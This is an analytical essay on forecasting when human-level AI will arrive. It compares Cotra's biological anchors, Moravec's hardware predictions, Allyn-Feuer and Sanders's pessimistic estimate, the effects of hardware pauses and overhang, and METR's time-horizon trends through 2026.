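Cotra's hardware assumption was a compromise between expecting a recent slowdown to last and expecting faster progress to return. Price-performance had doubled only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. But the faster trend before that had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology, and Nvidia's new A100 chip looked like a large improvement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gives an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic, since a sudden return to faster progress seemed hard to imagine. One reader replied that chips built for AI might improve faster than computing in general, at least for some years, as they did after 2023.

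The commenter also objected that Cotra used a single value for each of the three trends, so uncertainty about them did not widen her final range. Another reader noted that a wider range would have made early dates more likely as well as late ones.

#### What made the forecast too late

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked too late, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examined why. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a successor model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra and Davidson forecast hardware prices and spending fairly accurately, but they expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

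On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the gap came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She took her rate mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, then lowered it because she thought a transformative system would be harder to optimize than a simple benchmark.

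Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's central requirements at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold, so the error in growth rates alone shifts the forecast by about a decade. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Davidson's model also includes AI speeding up AI research, so the 2030 date is not simply Cotra's forecast with better data.

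The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. He was right that a few inputs controlled the result, but algorithmic progress turned out to be the most important one.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In a dialogue from a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky disputes the first step of this method. He thinks the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first but not the other two. The computing required must fall as knowledge grows, so the rising supply will eventually meet it, but forecasters can't work out when from the brain's speed.

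Yudkowsky's main reason for not dating human-level AI by the brain's computing power is that brains and programs use computation very differently. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another, and some problems take far less computation to solve that way. He compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He sees no better reason to expect it when computers match the brain's operations per second.

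The comparison with energy goes a little too far. More computation reliably improves the results of a given learning algorithm, whereas using more watts for the same computation doesn't. The brain's computing power is therefore at least relevant, even though we don't know how much computation a program would need to match the brain.

Defenders of Cotra's report responded mainly by making more modest claims for it. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of the critique concerns assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will develop AI. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, valued the method for setting limits on plausible dates. He thought that within a century the world would probably go from having too little computing power to run a brain-sized model to having plenty, even by conservative estimates.

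This is a sensible use of the method, but limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations allow dates for human-level AI that span many decades.

A bolder reply is that researchers soon find good algorithms for whatever computing power they have. If engineers are about as good at design as evolution was, they should build human-level AI soon after their machines match the brain's computing power. But this reply makes Moravec's early dates hard to defend, because computers passed his 1988 threshold more than twenty years ago.

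Yudkowsky also expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers might find a new approach that made her calculation irrelevant. As Astral Codex Ten points out, they had not found one by 2026. Larger models and better training methods kept producing fairly smooth gains, as Cotra had assumed. Yet forecasters have moved toward Yudkowsky's earlier dates. He was probably right that human-level AI could not be dated from the brain, but Cotra's largest error had a different cause from the one he warned about.

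### The same method with a pessimistic answer

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used brain computing power to argue for a long wait. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they require it to exist at scale by 2043. They list ten conditions, estimate the chance of each given the earlier ones, and multiply:

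0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.004, or 0.4%

The 16% is the chance that AI equivalent to one person will cost less than $25 an hour to run. It comes from four estimates:

- The brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least a million times Moravec's figure.
- AI will probably need somewhere between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than the brain, with a 20% chance that it falls outside that range.
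- Computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains.
- Hardware will improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years.

If hardware improves 100-fold, AI can meet the price only if it needs at most a thousandth of the brain's computation. A bell curve centered on the brain's computation, with 80% of its area within four orders of magnitude either way, puts the chance of that at 17%, close to their figure.

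Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a 100-fold gain in 15 years, or 36% a year, the most likely maximum for hardware. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips is higher, at 49% a year, though the bottom of its range is also 36%. Over the 2.75 years from the first quarter of the series to the last, price-performance rose 2.5-fold, slightly more than the 2.3-fold gain implied by that maximum. Most of the increase came from one new generation of chips, however, and the series ends before memory prices jumped in 2026.

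They also predicted that most gains would come from chip design, because nothing was ready to replace the transistor. So far, Nvidia's recent chips support this prediction.

Correcting the growth rate barely affects the paper's conclusion. If price-performance grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2043, it would rise almost 3,000-fold. Under the same bell curve, the chance of cheap operation would then be about 31% instead of 16%, and the final probability would rise from 0.4% to about 0.8%. Even if cheap operation and a sufficient supply of chips and power were both certain, the other eight conditions would keep the final probability at 5.4%.

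Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, although they defend their list as fair. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about chips than it seems.

### Was the hardware forecast right?

Moravec predicted arithmetic speed very well. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. By 2004 Virginia Tech had built a faster one for about $6 million by linking 1,100 Apple computers.

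The forecast of 10 trillion operations a second for $1,000 by 2030 also came true early. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) compares it with a graphics card from 2022 that performs about 80 trillion 16-bit operations a second and costs $2,000 to $4,000. That is 20 to 40 trillion operations a second per $1,000.

Hardware has roughly reached his 1998 target of 100 trillion operations a second per $1,000. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and cost about $26,000 in 2025, which comes to 38 trillion per $1,000. Epoch AI rates the price-performance of Nvidia's newer GB300 at 2.33 times the H100's, or about 90 trillion per $1,000. Adjusted for inflation since 1998, the GB300's figure exceeds the target, though these prices exclude the rest of the computer.

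Whether Moravec's forecast succeeded depends on what counts as an operation. He counted general-purpose instructions, and general-purpose processors improved much too slowly after 2005 to meet his dates. Graphics chips met them by doing thousands of calculations in parallel on low-precision numbers. Moravec got the speed right, but he had expected components based on quantum interference to sustain the pace.

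Moravec was badly wrong about memory. He observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS and assumed that they would continue to. At one byte per synapse, a brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, which fits this rule. A current Nvidia processor with 288 gigabytes does more than 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 7,000 MIPS per megabyte. At the prices forecast for high-bandwidth memory in 2027, 100 terabytes would cost $2.4 million to $4.4 million. Other kinds of storage are far cheaper but too slow for a program that has to go through all of its memory every second.

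### Was the threshold right?

Nobody can say yet which estimate of the brain's computing power is right, and the estimates are very far apart. At the GB300's price-performance, processors that match Moravec's estimate cost about $1,100. Processors that match AI Impacts' range cost $110,000 to $3.8 million, and most of that range is within AI Impacts' $2.6 million limit. Processors that match Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate cost $1 billion to $11 billion.

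The lower thresholds were clearly not enough on their own. AI developers have had machines well above Moravec's 100 million MIPS for years without producing human-level AI. His estimate still fails when his allowance for training is added. A computer 1,000 times as fast as his brain estimate would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020, and at fivefold annual growth the leading models would have passed 3 × 10²⁴ about two years later.

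Moravec may not have overrated computers or underrated the brain, since a much better algorithm might still run a human-level mind on one graphics card. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* suggests that a supercomputer of the 2010s will prove to have been powerful enough to run such a mind, though not necessarily to train it. If so, the threshold was right but useless for predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

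Cotra's central estimate has not yet been tested. At 10.7-fold annual growth, effective compute has risen a little over six orders of magnitude since 2020, about half of the twelve that the estimate calls for. Developers have ruled out only the easiest cases. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI can already do most tasks that take a person a few seconds, so training on such short tasks was evidently not enough for human-level AI.

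### Did capability follow?

In robotics, capability lagged well behind hardware. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected computer power to rise a thousandfold in a decade and make reptile-like robots possible. By 1999, research robots had roughly that increase in computer power, but the best commercial robots were still barely at the level of insects. Moravec now expected that by 2010 lizard-like robots with 5,000 MIPS would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage.

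That date passed too. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still described basic robot tasks as unsolved after decades of effort, although the graphics card from 2022 had about 16,000 times the computing power that Moravec allowed for a lizard. Moravec had said that this kind of result would be evidence against his assumption. He wrote in 1999 that if greater computing power was not enough, robots would still lack some animal or human skills even after their computers matched the whole brain.

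Software that works with text and code has done much better. METR reported in November 2026 that public AI models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, on METR's earlier tasks. Chips improved far less over those twenty months, so hardware reaching the brain's speed can't explain the timing.

AI Impacts argued in 2017 that if hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should appear at about the same time as human-level hardware. It therefore took a 30% chance that such hardware already existed as some evidence that software mattered too. That evidence is considerably stronger after nine more years of faster chips and still no human-level AI.

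Moravec's date of 2040 could still be about right. Astral Codex Ten puts current forecasts for human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But those forecasts rely on training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and on algorithms that improve threefold a year, and Moravec's calculation included neither.

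## What a pause or a jump in hardware does to an AI forecast

Moravec's dates depended on hardware alone, so a two-year pause in chip progress would have delayed them by two years. The pause matters less in a forecast that also counts spending, because developers can still get more computing power by buying more chips.

To see how much less, suppose that software stays fixed and that spending doesn't react to the pause. While chips stand still, training compute grows only through spending. By the end of the pause it has fallen below its old path by the amount that better chips would have added. From then on it grows at the old rate, so it reaches every later level late by

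delay = length of pause × (growth of price-performance ÷ growth of compute)

with both growth rates in natural logarithms. The fraction in brackets is the share of compute growth that comes from better chips.

At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year, a two-year pause leaves chips behind by a factor of 1.49², or 2.2. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, chip improvement accounts for 24% of compute growth, so the pause delays the forecast by 0.24 × 2 = 0.48 years, or about six months. If spending grows only 1.2-fold a year, chip improvement accounts for 69%, and the delay is about 16 months.

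| | Spending grows 3.5× a year | Spending grows 1.2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from a two-year pause | 6 months | 16 months |
| Time saved by a tenfold jump in price-performance | 1.4 years | 4.0 years |
| Wait for 100 times more compute | 2.8 years | 7.9 years |
| The same wait if chips never improve again | 3.7 years | 25 years |

These figures are illustrative, since buyers would probably react, some by spending more to make up for the missing improvement and others by cancelling projects that needed cheaper chips to be worthwhile. But the table does show how much the delay depends on spending growth. A permanent end to chip progress adds less than a year to the wait for 100 times more compute while budgets more than triple every year, but it adds 17 years once budgets grow slowly.

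### When chips catch up after a pause

The delays above apply if chips resume their old growth rate after the pause but never make up the lost growth. If the next generation of chips instead makes up the whole 2.2-fold shortfall at once, only milestones that would have fallen within the pause come late. The next table uses the slower spending growth.

| Extra compute needed | Wait with no pause | Two-year pause, full catch-up | Two-year pause, no catch-up |
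|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 0.3 years | 1.0 years | 1.0 years |
| 1.5× | 0.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 3× | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 10× | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 5.3 years |

For a ten-year forecast, then, whether chips catch up after a pause matters more than whether they pause. During a pause, it is hard to know whether they will catch up. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new AI computing capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of July 2026.

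### How fast a jump reaches AI developers

A jump in price-performance helps AI only as fast as factories make the new chips and developers buy them. Suppose developers own 1 unit of computing power and would normally buy 2 more in a year. A chip with ten times the price-performance goes on sale, but supply is limited, so only a quarter of the year's spending goes to it. Purchases come to 2 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 10) = 6.5 units. Developers end the year with 7.5 units instead of 3, so the tenfold jump in price-performance gives them only 2.5 times the computing power they would otherwise have had.

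Blackwell's share of spending on AI chips took a year to rise from a fifth to about four-fifths. Part of that spending soon moved to a newer Blackwell chip, the B300, which came to account for most of the computing power Nvidia sold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

The effect of a jump in hardware also depends on whether the new chip is faster or just cheaper. If factories are already running at full capacity, a chip ten times as fast adds computing power with every unit delivered, but one with the same speed at a tenth of the price adds none until someone builds more factories.

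The number of chips and their speed often rise together. The total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful. On a logarithmic scale, better chips accounted for a little over a quarter of the increase.

### A model in which software needs compute

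Software does not stay fixed, of course. Whitfill and colleagues let it improve, but only as fast as compute allows. They start from the formula in which the time horizon is some function F of algorithmic gain, A, multiplied by training compute, C. They then add a standard economic formula for how research produces ideas:

yearly increase in A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The main result takes four steps:

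1. Divide both sides by A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β.
2. Suppose E grows steadily. If A grows too slowly to keep up, this ratio rises and A speeds up. If A grows too fast, the ratio falls and A slows down. A therefore settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of E.
3. Substitute this into the formula for growth in capability. The growth rate of the time horizon equals returns to compute × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E).
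4. Assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of the compute for research and development (R&D). C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, so

growth of time horizon = returns to compute × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

If returns to compute are constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

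Whitfill and colleagues infer that returns were constant because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. This inference depends on their equations being right, so their test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families is an important check. If returns are constant, plotting log time horizon against log training compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

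A single slope fitted to 30 data points gave an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The trend may flatten at the top because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the balance between model size and data changed from one size to the next. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by calculating how much compute each model would have needed with the best balance, which raised R-squared to 0.949.

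This is decent evidence about F over a ten-thousandfold range of compute. But the algorithms within each family are the same, so the test can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments. The assumption about experiments matters more for predicting the effect of a pause.

#### What the model predicts

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own computing costs, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. Under this forecast, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the trend implies.

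Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that was due at the start of 2029 would arrive a year late, at the start of 2030, while one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late, at the start of 2036.

The delays get even longer if compute has diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the curve fitted the model families slightly better, and the delay for a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

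Spending slows in this forecast, but Whitfill and colleagues assume that the computing power a dollar buys keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. A pause in chip progress after 2028 would add to the delay, at a time when slower spending had made better chips more important.

In the model, the time horizon depends only on the amount of compute, so the two-year pause causes the same delays as with fixed software, six months while spending is growing fast and 16 months once it slows. If software instead improved threefold a year regardless of compute, the delays would shrink to about three and a half months and just under six. The dispute over software therefore changes the estimated delay by about two and a half months while spending is growing fast and about ten months once it slows.

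### Comparing the model with progress in 2026

The original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026 the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

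Compute has not sped up to match. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. By their equation, tenfold yearly growth in the time horizon would need roughly tenfold yearly growth in compute. OpenAI's total computing power has grown only about fourfold a year, doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests Anthropic's computing power has probably grown faster than OpenAI's, which might explain part of the gap.

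If a working month is about 167 hours, a 27-hour time horizon is 2.6 doublings short of one month. At the current pace, AI would reach a one-month horizon in less than ten months, well before both 2029 and 2033. This shows that something besides compute can change the pace. It doesn't refute the claim that slower compute growth would slow AI, because the forecast slowdown hasn't happened yet.

#### Are researchers the missing input?

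The most likely cause is the assumption that experiments, rather than research labor, limit software progress. Whitfill and colleagues adopted it partly to keep the equation simple, and they acknowledge that it is contestable. The assumption itself rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research keep speeding up AI progress without more chips.

Adding human researchers to the forecast changes the result only slightly. OpenAI's staff had grown about 1.6-fold a year, and if that rate continued, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

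If AI does research too, and the effective research workforce and compute both grow fourfold a year, these estimates imply that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by only about a third. This figure is uncertain because the AI systems doing research also run on chips, so a cut in compute would reduce their number.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several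 plausible interpretations.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the result rules out strong versions of the view that compute limits research, since extra labor roughly doubled the pace before compute became limiting. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, especially if new algorithms work only at larger scales. His argument is weakened by the fact that Anthropic's computing power was growing quickly, so we can't tell from this episode what extra labor would achieve during a pause.

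More labor probably doesn't fully explain the acceleration, either. In the version where compute and the workforce both grow fourfold, the time horizon still grows only about 3.4-fold a year. The estimated returns to compute come from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which are not reasoning models. Developers have since found new uses for compute, notably reinforcement learning, and Davidson also attributes some of the acceleration to these uses.

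### Would a pause store up a later jump?

The calculations so far concern a pause in hardware, but the debate about hardware overhang is mostly about the reverse, a ban on AI development during which chips keep improving. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as how much more capable leading developers could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by scaling up training compute. One can therefore express overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute.

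*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the worry with a thought experiment in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years, then lift the ban completely. Developers can then train systems with much more compute than before, so capabilities rise extremely fast, or jump, until they return to the old trend. *AI pause will likely backfire* gives this as one reason to oppose a pause, because a sudden jump could concentrate immense power in one or a few AI systems.

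How much extra compute would be available after a ban depends on what continues during it. If hardware price-performance kept growing 1.49-fold a year, it would improve 7.3-fold in five years. Without a ban, spending on the largest training runs would also grow 525-fold over that period on the current trend. Developers who returned after five years with their old budgets would therefore gain only as much compute as about 1.2 years of normal growth provides, which would leave them about 3.8 years behind the trend.

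*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a ban would also reduce investment in infrastructure and the number of people entering the field, and that a shortage of either could prevent a sharp jump afterward. The essay treats a recent hardware shortage as strong evidence for this.

A reader commenting on the essay drew the opposite conclusion from the shortage, arguing that developers who are short of chips should progress rapidly once they can get more. The reader supposed that three new generations of graphics cards would arrive during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much computing.

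The reader is right that a shortage of chips is a poor reason to expect extra chips to be useless. But the 64-fold estimate is far too high. It assumes a fourfold gain every year for three years, based on a comparison of how fast two graphics cards run AI models. At Epoch AI's rate, price-performance would improve 3.3-fold over those three years.

#### Chips that serve customers

A ban limited to large training runs could create a much bigger overhang, because companies would still buy chips to serve customers. There would probably be enough demand to justify buying them, since Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Few chips would sit idle during the ban, but developers could switch them from serving customers to training when it ended.

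A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a sense of how large this effect might be. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that AI companies limit the share of their compute that goes to improving capabilities and use the rest for customers and safety research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself at an accelerating rate) by a year.

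Going from 64% to 15% cuts compute for capabilities by a factor of 4.3. At fivefold annual growth, that equals about 11 months of growth, close to their estimate. A company that dropped the cap could regain all of that compute almost immediately, since it would already own the chips.

#### How quickly developers could use the extra compute

More compute doesn't instantly produce a more capable model. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that by August 2025 developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, without any very large jumps in capability. Similarly, the switch to graphics chips around 2010 made training compute grow faster but caused no sudden jump.

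AI Impacts asks whether a developer that resumes larger training runs would only return to its old rate of progress or would catch up to where it would have been. Taken literally, the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies that it would catch up, because algorithms adjust to the current level of experimental compute, and half of the adjustment takes only months when compute is growing fast. But the model leaves out researchers, and that omission matters most here. People who have not run large experiments for five years may need a long time to make the discoveries they missed, however many chips they have.

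*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no examples. This counts somewhat against a jump, but suitable cases must be rare, since they require something to hold a technology back while its main input keeps getting much cheaper.

After a long ban, AI progress would most plausibly speed up for a while and recover part of the lost time. It could recover nearly all of it only if hardware investment and research both continued during the ban.

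### Extrapolating capability directly

Forecasters can avoid many of these questions by extrapolating capability directly. A trend in time horizons already includes the effects of better chips, higher spending and new algorithms, so forecasters don't have to separate these effects or estimate how much computing the brain does.

METR's method is fairly simple. Its staff time people on a set of tasks, or estimate the time when nobody suitable has finished a task, and have each AI model attempt the tasks several times. They then fit a curve:

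success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the 80% time horizon is a tenth of the 50% one, so milestones at 80% reliability come much later than the same milestones at 50%.

#### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

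The time horizons are quite uncertain. METR says that its older set had only about 230 tasks and that confidence intervals often extended a factor of two in each direction. Better results on easy tasks can also lower a model's time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and lowered the estimate for hard tasks.

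Time-horizon measurements are particularly weak for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The harder tasks in the November update were meant to address this problem.

These errors have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. If every time horizon is too high by a factor of two, the forecast is early by one doubling, or 3.6 months at the current pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR used stronger people for harder tasks, which is a possible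 source of bias.

An error in the doubling time distorts the forecast more. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings. That would take 22 months at the current pace, but 43 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

The pace has changed a lot. The table combines Greenblatt's estimates with METR's from November 2026.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
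|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3× |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5× |
| November 2026 estimate | about 3.6 months | 10× |

Some of this might come from the scale, because the difficulty of a tenfold increase in time horizon depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That could have exaggerated progress in earlier years, but it can't explain the rise since March 2025, when the time horizon was already about an hour.

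#### Does the trend apply to real work?

METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, and the models are weaker where success requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from the November update. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

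Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He extrapolated an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September 2026. His central estimate from OpenAI's data on its own research work was about 12 minutes, which makes the extrapolated figure 133 times as long. Google's data gave an even shorter time.

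The comparison is rough, partly because real requests can be impossible or badly specified. If more than a fifth of requests fail for these reasons, no model can have an 80% time horizon. Still, a large gap is credible because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge.

The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. If real work always lags by a factor of 133, it is seven doublings behind, or about two years at the current pace. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026. If it keeps growing, the benchmark's growth rate is wrong for real work, and the error in forecast dates will grow too.

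#### Breaks in the trend

A direct extrapolation also doesn't include why capability is rising, so it can't be used to predict a change in the causes. METR fits an exponential because straight lines and curves that accelerate toward infinity matched the data less well. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because a curve fitted only to its early part can give very different ceilings. These are sound reasons for describing the past with an exponential, but they provide little basis for predicting what would happen if spending or chip progress stopped.

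A forecast based on the trend has already missed a speedup. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses a forecast that AI agents would still fail about half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. By February, Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the forecast no longer looked plausible.

Knowing the inputs to AI progress can help a forecast, but it doesn't guarantee good timing. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November estimate was still about tenfold. The reasoning may still prove right, but anyone who had already lowered a forecast because of it would have been too pessimistic for 2026.

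A slowdown would also take time to show up in the measurements. If the doubling time of the time horizon suddenly lengthened from 3.6 months to 7.2, the horizon would take 7.2 months to fall to half the level of the old trend, and even that gap is within METR's usual margin of error for a single model. Cuts in chip orders and data center construction would be visible sooner, because a large data center takes about two years to build.
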